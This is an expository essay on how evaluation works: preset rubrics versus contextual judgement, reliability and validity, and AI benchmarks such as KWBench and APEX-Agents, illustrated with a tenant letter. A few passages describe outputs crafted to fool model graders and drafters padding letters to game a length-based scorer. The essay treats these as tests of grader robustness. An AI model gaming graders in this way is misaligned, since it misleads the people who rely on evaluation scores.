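# Measurement and contextual judgement in evaluation: when criteria can be fixed in advance

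## What an evaluation consists of

Evaluation is finding out how good something is, or what it is worth. Teachers evaluate essays, safety inspectors evaluate buildings, and governments evaluate the programmes they pay for. *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* (Scriven, 1999) treats evaluation as a discipline with more than twenty recognised fields that share an underlying logic. Evaluators in these fields work in two broad ways. Some list in advance what will count, then check each piece of work against the list. Others give the work to a competent person, who examines it in its setting and only then decides what matters. The choice affects who can grade, how often graders agree, and whether the people who produce the work can know beforehand what a good result looks like.

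A landlord has to tell the tenants of a building to move out for six weeks during repairs. One person drafts the letter, and another decides whether it is fit to send. Anyone with the builders' schedule and a list of tenants can check the dates, the addresses and the length. It is harder to judge whether the wording is considerate, because that depends on who the readers are. "Please arrange alternative accommodation" is ordinary in a letter to a firm that rents flats for visiting staff, but cold in a letter to a retired couple who have lived in the building for thirty years and have nowhere obvious to go.

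### The parts of an evaluation

The letter is the work, meaning the thing being evaluated. Much of the vocabulary for the other parts comes from research on grading students. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) defines a criterion as a property of a piece of work and a standard as a particular level of quality. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. For example, clarity is a criterion, and "clear enough that no tenant needs to phone the office" is a standard on that criterion. The verdict is the evaluator's conclusion, such as a grade, a ranking or a decision to send the letter.

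An evaluator with more than one criterion also needs a way to combine the findings into one verdict. BetterEvaluation's *The application of the logic of evaluation to the real world*, which summarises an article about evaluating a car, lists four steps: define the criteria, set the standards, measure performance, and synthesise the results into a judgement. Scriven regards the last step as far from simple deduction, because it joins factual premises to value premises, and a complex case may involve several hundred of them. For example, it is a fact that the letter gives nine days' notice, and a value premise that a family needs longer than that to find somewhere to live. The evaluator needs both to conclude that the notice is too short.

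A combination rule makes the synthesis explicit. One common rule in education, which Sadler calls "rate-weight-sum", has the grader score each criterion, multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here V is the total, each s is the score on a criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose the letter scores 10 out of 10 for accuracy, 9 for clarity and 2 for consideration towards its readers, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 5 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 8.1, so the letter looks good. A landlord who required at least 5 on every criterion would reject the same letter with the same scores, because the rule for combining them is different.

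Strict rules of this second sort are common in the testing of AI systems. GDP.pdf is a test in which models answer questions about long professional documents. It has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria written by experts, or about thirteen per task, and a model earns credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported a best score of 33.2% under this rule, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model can score this low while meeting most criteria. One that met each criterion nine times in ten, with independent misses, would pass only about a quarter of tasks with thirteen criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes another rule, used in a test of office software tasks, under which a model scores zero for a task if it breaks any prohibition and otherwise receives the percentage of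 objectives it completed.

Some evaluators doubt that evaluation runs through these parts. In *The evolving syntheses of program value*, Stake, Migotsky and colleagues object to Scriven's claim that criteria and standards are its basic logic. They think people value things as they perceive them, and that repeatedly refining this response is more basic than any list. They also doubt that a governed final synthesis reduces bias, since bias can enter through the statements that go into it. Much of their objection concerns whether criteria come before the verdict. A housing adviser may wince at the landlord's letter before knowing why, and so reach a verdict without consulting any criteria. To explain that verdict, though, the adviser will have to name some. Sadler makes this point about all evaluative explanation, so the vocabulary of criteria remains useful even to people who think criteria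 come after the verdict.

### Analytic and holistic grading

In analytic grading, the evaluator scores each criterion separately and combines the scores by a rule. For example, a teacher gives an essay 7 for evidence, 5 for structure and 8 for style, then adds them up. In holistic grading, the evaluator judges overall quality directly and gives reasons afterwards. The teacher reads the essay, decides that it deserves a B, and then explains that strong evidence made up for a loose structure. According to Sadler, holistic grading prevailed in many parts of higher education until the mid-1990s. Universities then moved steadily towards analytic schemes, in part so that students could see the reasons for their grades. These schemes usually use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights or descriptions of performance levels.

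Both methods involve judgement, but the analytic grader makes several small judgements and the holistic grader makes one large one. According to *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989), the analytic grader also assumes that the chosen criteria are sufficient for every case, that they do not overlap, and that the formula will rarely produce a verdict that conflicts with a reading of the whole.

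Holistic grading can also use descriptions written in advance. Some institutions give graders a paragraph describing typical work at each grade, and the grader picks the paragraph that best fits the work without scoring any criterion separately.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated evaluations of the same work agree. If two teachers mark an essay independently and both give it 62, or one teacher gives it 62 twice a month apart, the marking looks reliable. Validity is how far an evaluation measures the quality it is meant to measure. A driving test is valid to the extent that the people who pass it can drive safely. A National Academies Press text on testing describes reliability as whether a test measures something consistently and validity as what it measures.

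An evaluation can be reliable without being valid. A program that graded essays by counting their commas would give the same essay the same mark every time, but the mark wouldn't measure the essay's quality. Unreliability does reduce validity, though. If one grader passes the tenant letter and another fails it, at least one of them has misjudged its quality.

Reliability is also much easier to establish than validity. A researcher can calculate reliability from the verdicts alone, but testing validity requires something to compare them with, ideally an external outcome, meaning a later or independent fact. The landlord will have an outcome of a kind, the number of tenants who moved out on time and the number who rang up in distress. For a student essay there is often nothing comparable. Sadler writes that then "the final court of appeal is to another qualitative judgment", and a second marker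 does not change this, because the second marker uses the same method as the first. This may partly explain why the long debate over analytic and holistic grading has been mostly about reliability. Agreement between graders is desirable, but it cannot show which method reflects the quality of the work more accurately.

### Two questions about a criterion

An evaluator may settle on a criterion before or after seeing the work. Whether applying that criterion takes judgement, or anyone could do it, is a separate question. People often confuse the two by assuming that criteria fixed in advance are objective and that criteria found along the way are subjective.

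A preset criterion is fixed before the evaluator sees the work, while an emergent criterion is one the evaluator recognises as relevant only on seeing it. Criteria also differ in how work is judged against them. Sadler's 1989 article separates sharp criteria, which have an abrupt boundary such as that between correct and incorrect, from fuzzy criteria, which shade continuously from one state to another. A criterion can therefore be preset and sharp, preset and fuzzy, emergent and sharp, or emergent and fuzzy.

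| | Anyone can check it | Applying it takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Preset | A word limit | "Coherent argument" on a rubric |
| Emergent | A factual slip that no checklist covered, first noticed while grading | An unforeseen quality, noticed and judged on the spot |

The word limit is the simplest case. The landlord decides that the letter must fit within 300 words, and counting the words shows whether it does. Sadler names length and referencing style as properties of written work that a grader can count or check, much like measuring a physical quantity, but adds that a large proportion of assessment criteria are not like this.

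A criterion can be chosen in advance and still require judgement when it is applied. A teacher can put "coherent argument" on a rubric months before the essays arrive, and two conscientious graders may still disagree about whether an essay meets it. Sadler's example of a fuzzy criterion is originality, a word with no exact meaning apart from its context.

Suppose the landlord's draft tells tenants to leave on "Monday 14 June", but 14 June is a Sunday. Nobody had thought to put "weekdays must match dates" on the checklist. Once one grader notices the error, though, any grader can confirm it with a calendar. A criterion that emerges only from reading the draft can therefore still be applied without special skill.

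The draft might also describe the six weeks as a chance for a summer break. No checklist included misplaced cheerfulness, so the grader needs judgement to see that the remark matters and to decide how much. A reader who knows that many of the tenants could not afford a holiday will see it as a serious fault, but in a letter to better-off tenants it might be harmless or even welcome.

Measurement and contextual judgement are at opposite corners of the table. Measurement is evaluation by preset, explicit criteria, meant to give the same verdict whoever applies them. It suits some open-ended work very well. Sadler describes technical assignments in which students design a way to solve a class of problems and assessors test the designs for effectiveness, efficiency and robustness. If nothing else about the designs has value, those three criteria are all that "quality" means there. In contextual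 judgement, a competent person decides what matters, and how much, by responding to the work in its setting. Writing is a familiar example. Sadler collected at least 50 published criteria for written composition, including tone and sense of audience, whereas the customary lists have seven to ten. A competent judge uses whichever criteria from the larger pool are salient to the piece.

Much evaluation falls in the other two cells, which affects how to interpret the evidence. If graders with a shared rubric disagree, the cause may be vague wording, so the disagreement alone does not count against fixing criteria early. If a checklist misses a fault, the relevant criterion was not set in advance, but a clerk might still be able to confirm the fault. An emergent criterion can also become a preset one. A grader who discovers a criterion in the third letter of forty can set it before reading the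 fourth. This is one form of criteria drift, a change in an evaluator's criteria caused by grading itself.

### How people grade AI outputs now

The same distinctions apply to grading AI outputs. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and sorts them partly by what the evaluators compared outputs with: an objective value such as a correct answer, a rubric, someone's subjective judgement, or nothing at all. Benchmarking, which compares systems on standard sets of tasks and often uses correct answers, accounted for 57% of the sample. Five methods are now common.

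- Tests. A program runs or inspects the output and returns pass or fail. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, works this way.
- Reference answers. The grader compares the output with a known correct answer. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, a second AI model checks whether the two answers are equivalent.
- Rubrics with model judges. A model judge is an AI model that grades outputs. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of current tests, includes HealthBench, in which a model judge applies physician-written rubrics to replies in 5,000 health conversations.
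- Preference votes. A person or a model judge sees two outputs and picks the better one, and a formula borrowed from chess ratings turns many such votes into a ranking. The catalogue's example is AA-3D, where voters compare interactive 3D scenes without knowing which model built them.
- Expert review. Specialists read the output and give their opinion. In one study that Burden and colleagues describe, human reviewers found research ideas from language models more novel than ideas from people, but less feasible.

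Tests and reference answers are close to pure measurement. Rubrics fix the criteria in advance, but the model judge still has to use judgement to apply many of them. Expert review is closest to contextual judgement. Preference votes are harder to place because the organiser may tell voters what to look for or let them decide. A practitioner's overview, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, recommends scoring outputs one at a time for properties such as faithfulness to a source text, and comparing them in pairs for subjective ones such as tone and persuasiveness. Many of the studies behind that advice tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the advice may apply to current models better than the error rates those studies reported.

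Evaluators also mix these methods within a single test. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase gives models 91 tasks from simulated business projects. Model judges check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria and compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and on presentation. A formula combines the results into one rating. Similarly, a landlord with several drafts of the tenant letter could check the facts against a calendar and an address list and compare the drafts side by side for tone, though whoever compared them would still need to know something about the tenants.

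## Checking work against criteria fixed in advance

Supporters of measurement start from the premise that anyone who calls a letter considerate has already decided what consideration involves, even if they haven't written it down. Writing the criteria down lets other people object to them before the verdict, and can reveal that two graders mean different things by the same word. Social scientists have worked on this problem for more than fifty years because they try to measure disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. Researchers have recently adapted their methods to the evaluation of AI.

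### From a concept to a score

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use "construct" to mean an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. Researchers have to make assumptions to infer it from things they can observe. Income is a common stand-in for socioeconomic status, but someone still has to decide how to measure income. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a person received in a rolling one-month period. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The addition was correct, but the method made no allowance for two paydays in one period. Even measuring height involves choices, such as whether shoes count and whether standing height is the relevant figure for someone who uses a wheelchair.

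*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to set out four levels between a vague idea and a number. Its main example is text that demeans social groups. The last column below applies the same levels to the letter asking tenants to move out during repairs.

| Level | Demeaning text | A considerate letter |
|---|---|---|
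| Broad idea | Everything people might mean by "demeaning" | Everything tenants might mean by "considerate" |
| Explicit definition | Chosen groups, and patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease | Gives a month's notice, offers help finding a place to stay, names someone to ring |
| Instrument | Annotators, guidelines and a rule for adding up the patterns they find | Three yes-or-no questions |
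| Score | The number of patterns in an output | The number of yeses |

Defining the broad idea takes an argument about meaning. Building the instrument is more practical and involves choosing annotators, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running pilots to find ambiguities. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to separate the two jobs, because people who could not assess the instrument can still say that the definition is wrong. A colleague might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs. People with disabilities might say that the list should include calling them "inspirational".

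AI researchers often go straight from a concept to a test of it, without first defining the concept. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who received no precise definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

For *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) held six workshops in which 23 people tested an existing definition of erasure before anyone built an instrument to measure it. Erasure is a harm that includes denying that a group exists or that it has suffered. The participants sorted example sentences into erasure, other harm and no harm, and proposed definitions of their own. Their understanding mostly matched the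 existing definition, but they also found gaps and unclear boundaries in it. Settling the definition before building the instrument is attractive because the long discussion with the people affected can happen once, and evaluators can then apply the instrument to any number of outputs.

Measurements can also reflect the setting if someone studies it early enough. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) imagine a rail operator that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. Managers and staff ask, in everyday terms, whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. The evaluators turn these worries into named concepts, here productivity and accountability. They then list the evidence that would bear on each, including some they can gather only in the workplace. The landlord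 could do something similar by asking tenants what they would need from a letter before anyone drafts one.

### When advance criteria are enough

Defining criteria carefully doesn't guarantee that they settle how good a piece of work is. They can do so if four conditions hold:

- Together, the criteria exhaust what quality means for this kind of work.
- People can decide each criterion without dispute.
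- The rule for combining the results has a justification.
- No criterion depends on what the outputs turn out to be like.

Measurement theorists discuss exhaustiveness as content validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on model judges, describes as capturing all relevant aspects of a concept. Sadler proposes a demanding test for it. An evaluator looks for a work that is plainly outstanding but does not excel on every criterion, and then for one that is strong on every criterion but not actually good. The list of criteria is sufficient if the evaluator cannot find, or even invent, a work of either kind.

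The rule for combining criteria has to be justified separately, because even the right criteria can be combined wrongly. If evaluators score outputs by counting demeaning patterns, an output with two mild comparisons is rated twice as demeaning as an output with one vicious comparison. Wallach and colleagues use the term structural validity for the requirement that the arithmetic match the way the parts relate to the whole.

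Choosing criteria independently of the outputs helps evaluators compare them fairly. If a grader adds a criterion on reaching the tenth letter, the first nine have faced a different test. Evaluators may still learn from earlier work, as long as they settle the criteria before they see the work they will judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask people who use model judges how they chose and validated their criteria, what the criteria miss, and whether they changed them after tuning the judge.

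Some work comes close to meeting all four conditions. Sadler exempts one such class, the technical assignments mentioned earlier, from his criticism of preset criteria. Assessors judge these assignments on correctness (how far the design produces real solutions), efficiency (how much time and other overhead it uses) and robustness (how well it handles difficult cases and known sources of trouble). They can often establish these by counting, measuring or running standard tests. Students have wide freedom in designing the solution, but this does not make quality open-ended. The criteria usually come from the discipline or industry concerned.

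Suppose students write programs that plan delivery routes. Testers can check whether each route reaches every address, how long the program takes and what it does when a road is closed. These criteria are sufficient only if nothing else about the program matters. If another team will maintain the code, for example, readability matters too. The testers also need to know what the program is for before they can combine the results, since a courier firm may prefer a slower program that never fails to a fast one that sometimes fails.

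### Two current tests built on rubrics

Professional work meets these conditions less easily than a route planner does. Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much of it designers can evaluate by breaking it into yes-or-no criteria.

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, presents 223 workplace tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is the wrong one. One of them asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The background file shows that three colleagues have quit over the engineer's behaviour, that the engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful termination, and that nobody else looks after three critical systems. An experienced manager would realise that the plan may end up as evidence in court. Each task goes through the same process:

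1. Practitioners help record how an expert would read the situation, the insight that a good answer needs and the mistakes that a weaker answer would make.
2. At least three language models independently draft criteria from these notes. Maloo then selects 15: five mandatory, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal".
3. A model judge receives the answer and a single criterion, and returns pass or fail. It never sees the other criteria, so it cannot let a strength in one area excuse a weakness in another.
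4. A formula combines the 15 results. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise the score is 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g and i are the proportions of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the answer meets.

An answer that meets every mandatory criterion, four of the five good-to-have ones, and two of the five ideal ones therefore scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.78.

For the engineer's plan, one mandatory criterion is that the engineer can meet every goal alone, because otherwise the engineer could blame a missed goal on colleagues who refused to cooperate. Another is that the plan avoids feedback from peers, which the engineer could attack as biased. Every leading model that Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan and scored zero. Across all the tasks, the best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met every mandatory criterion 27.9% of the time, though newer models may do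 better. On the tasks where it scored zero, Opus 4.6 still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, so a plain average would have given it considerable credit for polished answers that addressed the wrong problem.

KWBench comes nearer to a complete list of criteria because it tests whether an answer would mislead a non-specialist who relied on it, which is a narrower question than whether the answer is excellent. As Maloo points out, people can agree that a particular failure is real without agreeing on the ideal answer. KWBench is weaker on whether people can decide every criterion without dispute. Some criteria require the answer to explain why something happens, and the judge has instructions to pass an explanation that covers the substance imperfectly, so two careful readers could disagree about whether an explanation passes. Maloo relied on a single judge and acknowledges that agreement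 needs to be formally checked. The combination rule is also only partly justified. One unsafe goal can ruin a legal document, which is a good reason for the zero, but it does not explain why the good-to-have criteria carry 0.35 of the score rather than 0.30.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals first spent five to ten days acting out client projects, which produced emails, spreadsheets and reports, about 166 files per project. They then wrote tasks that an agent could complete using those files. One short task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places, with instructions on which share price and earnings figure to use.

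For each task, experts wrote one to ten statements, about four on average, that a grader could mark true or false. This rubric included only what an answer must contain for the task to count as complete. The experts also wrote a model answer and graded it by hand to confirm that the rubric fitted the task. As a further check, other experts did 96 of the tasks from scratch and found a minor problem with the instructions, rubric or supporting information in 10% of them. The team then corrected similar problems in other tasks.

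A model judge then graded each statement separately, giving about 125,000 grades in all. An agent passed a task only if it met every statement. At launch in January, the leading agent passed 24.0% of the time, although it met 39.5% of the criteria on average. The judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of the 747 grades compared. If errors were independent, all four grades on a typical task would be right about 94% of the time.

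That is strong evidence that the judge applies the statements as experts would, but because the experts graded against the same list, it doesn't show that the list includes everything a client would care about. While creating the tasks, the writers also looked at answers from three AI agents and adjusted the tasks to make them harder. All three agents later appeared in the rankings, so the benchmark may be harder for them than for other agents.

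### Checking a value or checking a judgement

Both benchmarks produce yes-or-no results, but that format can hide a good deal of judgement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, have a useful rule for deciding which criteria need judgement. They use rubrics to train a model that answers questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model finds that value in the answer and an ordinary program compares it with the correct one. The language model does not see the correct value, so it cannot copy it. If a criterion depends on meaning, a model judge decides it and can award full, partial or no credit.

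Their rule is that the program should check a value taken from the answer, never the language model's judgement of it. Suppose the criterion is that the answer correctly places a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle. A designer could have the language model reply "true" or "false" and the program check for "true". The comparison would be exact, but the model would already have done all the judging.

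The same applies to the tenant letter. A program can take the moving date from the letter and compare it with the builders' schedule. But if a model reads the letter and reports that the tone is considerate, checking the report for the word "considerate" adds nothing. By this standard, the price-to-earnings ratio in APEX-Agents is a value, while many of KWBench's criteria are still judgements, though small and specific ones.

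About 61% of the criteria that Yu and colleagues used to train their grading model were of the checkable kind. When they compared grading with and without the program, accuracy on ordinary answers was almost the same (95.0% with it and 95.3% without). On answers written to fool the grader, the program reduced the rate of undeserved passes from 21.2% to 18.0%. On answers that never stated a final choice, it reduced the rate from 15.1% to 11.5%. Exact comparison therefore prevents some undeserved passes, but the language model can still extract the wrong value.

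### Scoring two letters

Evaluators often combine scores with a weighted sum, as in the earlier example of a single letter. Suppose two people now each draft the tenant letter. The landlord decided in advance to score completeness, clarity and tone out of 10, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| | Completeness (0.4) | Clarity (0.4) | Tone (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 8.0 |
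| Letter B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Letter A has every date and phone number and is easy to follow, but its tone is cold. Letter B is decent throughout. A gains 2.0 points on B for completeness and clarity and loses 1.0 for tone, so it wins by one point.

Under the landlord's weights, two points of tone are worth one point of completeness. Anyone can calculate how much the result depends on this exchange rate. If tone has weight t and the other two criteria share the rest equally, letter A scores 9.5 − 7.5t and letter B scores 7 whatever t is. The letters tie when t is one third, and B wins when t is higher. Someone who prefers letter B can therefore say exactly what they disagree with, although they may also object that no exchange rate is right when a single fault can spoil a letter. Yu and colleagues allow for such faults by setting the total to zero if an answer fails any criterion they have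 marked as essential.

### What evaluators gain

Fixed criteria make results comparable. Different graders can ask the same questions about a letter from March and a letter from October. Sadler reports that many educators think it fairer to compare students with a fixed standard than with each other, because students can't control who else is in the class. But the comparison depends on the quality of the instrument, and Wallach and colleagues warn that evaluators must check its validity again whenever they use it in a new setting.

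People also know in advance how their work will be judged. A student who knows the criteria can shape an essay to the task, and a drafter who knows that tone carries a fifth of the marks can decide how much effort to put into it. Sadler accepts the values behind this, including openness and freedom from surprises, but argues that preset criteria may not be the only way to honour them. Students could also learn what good work looks like by judging many examples themselves.

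People who know the criteria before they start work can use them to appeal a grade afterwards. If letter A wrongly loses marks for leaving out the builders' phone number, its author can point to the line where the number appears. The author can also challenge the 2 for tone, although that would be a disagreement about how to read the letter. It is harder to answer a grader who says only that the letter isn't quite right.

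The last gain is that each item costs little to check. Building an instrument can be expensive. APEX-Agents drew on 256 experts averaging about 13 years' experience, but once they had written the rubrics, a model could apply them to more than 30,000 attempts. A housing association that sends hundreds of such letters a year might recover the cost quickly, while a landlord who sends one in ten years would gain little.

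## Judging work in its context

A landlord who writes to tenants once in ten years might skip the scoring system and show the draft to a housing adviser. The adviser asks who the tenants are, reads the letter and rejects it because it presents six weeks away from home as a holiday to people who will find the move hard. The adviser notices this misplaced cheerfulness while reading, without having been asked to look for it.

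### A definition

In contextual judgement, a competent person examines a piece of work in its setting and uses what they find to decide which properties count and how much. They claim that their verdict is correct, so other competent people who examined the same work in the same setting ought to agree. They may use a checklist, as long as it doesn't decide the outcome.

A personal preference does not bind other people in this way. The adviser may dislike exclamation marks without thinking this is a reason to reject the letter, and if a colleague likes them, neither is mistaken. But if the colleague thinks the holiday remark will comfort the tenants and the adviser doesn't, one of them is wrong about how the tenants will react.

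Contextual judgement also differs from following an unstated rule. Suppose that for years the adviser has rejected every letter longer than a page without noticing the pattern. A colleague could work out the rule from the rejections and a clerk could then apply it, so the criterion was fixed in advance even though it was unwritten. One way to test whether the adviser does more than this is to present a letter that needs a second page for a map. An adviser who approves it and can explain why the extra length does no harm in this case isn't simply applying the one-page rule. But the exception might follow a second unwritten rule, so a few cases cannot settle the question.

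An adviser who judges a letter in context should change the verdict when the letter or its readers change in a relevant way, and only then. It is therefore consistent to pass "Please arrange alternative accommodation" in a letter to a firm and reject it in a letter to a retired couple. An arbitrary verdict, such as one decided by tossing a coin, doesn't depend on the work, so it would stay the same if somebody swapped the drafts.

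### Applying a concept and looking for one

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) describes judgement as thinking of a particular case as falling under something general, such as a concept or rule. Kant calls the judgement determinant if the judge already has the rule and only needs to place the case under it, and reflective if the judge has only the case and must find a concept for it.

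A clerk who checks the letter against a 300-word limit makes a determinant judgement. An adviser who senses that something is wrong with the holiday remark, and then works out what, makes a reflective one. This distinction closely matches the one between preset and emergent criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*, Kant extends reflective judgement beyond art to scientific tasks, such as sorting natural things into genera and species.

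Kant uses beauty to show how people can expect others to agree with a judgement without having a rule that proves it. Someone who calls a rose beautiful expects everyone to agree, although no rule could force them to, whereas someone who finds its smell pleasant speaks only for themselves. That remains true even if most people like the smell. Kant describes a host who knows how to please every guest, but whose rules are only generalisations about what guests enjoy. Similarly, a vote in which 90% of people prefer one AI output is evidence about their preferences, but somebody still has to argue that the output is better.

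It is harder to show that anyone has a right to expect agreement about beauty. Kant argues that pleasure in a beautiful thing arises when imagination and understanding work together freely, without settling on a concept. The same two faculties cooperate when people see that an object is green and square. Since people may expect others to share such ordinary perceptions, Kant concludes that they may expect others to share the pleasure. Critics reply that if this free cooperation occurs in all perception, everything should seem beautiful. If it needs something more than ordinary perception, they add, other people might lack whatever that is, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers still disagree about whether Kant has an answer.

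Much everyday evaluation can avoid this difficulty because the work has a purpose. Kant distinguishes being beautiful from being good for a purpose, and holds that concepts can support claims about the second. An adviser can argue from the letter's purpose, which is to get people out of the building on time with as little distress as possible. The distinction between applying a criterion and finding one is therefore more useful to most graders than Kant's theory of beauty.

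### Why no description guarantees grace

By the 1950s, writers on aesthetics often insisted that judgements of taste are not mechanical, but Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, complained that none of them seemed to have explained what this meant. He began by separating two kinds of remark. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a painting uses pale blues or that a novel has many characters, but it takes taste to see that the painting is serene or that the characters never come to life. Sibley used "taste" to mean an ability to notice things, and explicitly excluded the sense of liking them.

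Aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A vase is graceful because of its curves, and changing them may destroy its grace. Sibley argues that no set of ordinary features, however large, guarantees that "graceful" applies.

| Concept | What is enough for it to apply |
|---|---|
| Square | Four equal sides and four right angles |
| Intelligent | Enough items from an open-ended list, such as solving chess problems and mastering facts, each of which can count only in favour |
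| Valid contract | Offer and acceptance, unless something such as fraud or duress defeats them |
| Graceful | No description in ordinary terms |

Sibley's main evidence is that features typical of one aesthetic quality are typical of others too. Pale colours, slimness and gentle curves go with delicacy, but they also go with insipidity. An object described entirely in terms typical of delicacy may turn out, on inspection, to be merely anaemic. The same feature can also have opposite effects in different works. Regular metre and rhyme give one poem its power and make another monotonous, and a pale patch that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. Sibley thinks a finer vocabulary would not help, because the quality depends on the exact combination of features in that object.

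Ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting of two pale bars on a pale fawn ground cannot be garish. A grader could therefore safely use a checklist to exclude some descriptions of a work, even if no checklist could establish that a description applies.

Sibley's thesis is also narrower than a general case against rubrics. It concerns the step from ordinary features to aesthetic qualities, and Sibley treats the step from those qualities to an overall verdict as a separate question. A rubric can list "graceful" in advance without contradicting the thesis, as long as someone with taste applies it. The thesis also doesn't cover every word whose use requires judgement. Sibley suggests that "discourteous" works like "intelligent", in that enough evidence of the right kind makes it impossible to deny that the word applies. The same may well be true of "inconsiderate" in the tenant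 letter example. Nobody needs taste to apply it to a letter that gives two days' notice, insults the tenants and leaves out the phone number.

The main objection is that some aesthetic concepts have sufficient conditions. In *Some Remarks on Descriptive and Negative Aesthetic Concepts*, Dadejík and Kubalík report the philosopher Tomáš Kulka's argument that descriptive aesthetic concepts, and some negative ones, are governed by conditions. They reply that Kulka has failed to appreciate Sibley's central thesis.

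Sibley had already allowed for awkward cases. A description of a face with one rheumy eye, the other missing, a wart-covered nose and a twisted mouth may be enough to justify "ugly", but Sibley regards such cases as marginal. Among drinking glasses, thinner may reliably mean more delicate, but Sibley says that people who merely follow this rule have not shown that they understand delicacy until they can recognise it where no rule is available. This defends the claim about what taste involves, but a rule that reliably picks out delicate glasses is still useful to someone who has to sort them, whether or not that person has taste.

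### Knowledge that people cannot state

A housing adviser may be sure that a letter is wrong but unable to say why. In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) argues that this can happen because people who attend to a whole rely on its parts without attending to them. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to explain how, and a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

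Recognition works in a similar way. People can read moods in a face without being able to list the signs. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they learn to recognise it by practising at the bedside under a teacher.

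Failing to explain a verdict is not evidence of hidden knowledge, though. Polanyi describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. The participants came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but picked out the wrong ones when asked to identify them. The experimenters could tell that the participants had learnt something because their expectations were correct. An adviser who can say only that a letter feels wrong deserves the same trust if earlier letters that felt wrong to the adviser went on to upset people.

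People may later be able to put into words what they can't say today. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the actions in a skill, and that analysing a whole into parts can deepen people's understanding if they then put the parts back together. Two passages from his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge*, reproduced in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), describe the rules of an art as maxims, which help people who already have practical knowledge but "cannot replace this knowledge". For example, "deal with the reader's worries first" is good advice to an experienced drafter, but a beginner might follow it in a letter that contains only good news. Some arguments against listing criteria in advance depend on a further question, whether some criteria can never be put into words.

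### Predicting people's ratings

People learn the word "graceful" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to things they have never seen, so graceful things seem to share some pattern, however complicated. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about words such as "kind". *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of the view that the actions a moral concept covers need not share any natural feature. It responds to an objection by Jackson and colleagues that concepts apply to things because of how those things are. If there is a pattern, a computer might learn it from enough rated examples even if nobody could write it down.

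Sibley imagines a man without taste who studies other people's remarks, forms generalisations from them and is often right when he calls something delicate. Sibley says that the man is guessing rather than seeing the delicacy himself, and that a slight change in an object might make his calculations wrong at any time.

Suppose experienced readers approve 500 of 1,000 tenant letters. Of the letters they approve, 450 are longer than 200 words, because considerate drafters tend to explain more. Of the letters they reject, only 50 are that long. A program that approves every letter over 200 words agrees with the readers 900 times out of 1,000. Drafters then find out about the program and pad every letter past 200 words. If the letters are otherwise no better or worse, the readers, who never judged by length, still approve 500, while the program approves all 1,000 and so agrees with them only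 half the time.

Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence of shared criteria when the test letters resemble those used to train the program. Better evidence would come from letters on which the possible criteria give different results, such as long cold ones and short kind ones, or from pairs that differ only in the holiday remark. If the program's predictions still matched the readers' judgements on these letters, it would be using criteria much closer to theirs.

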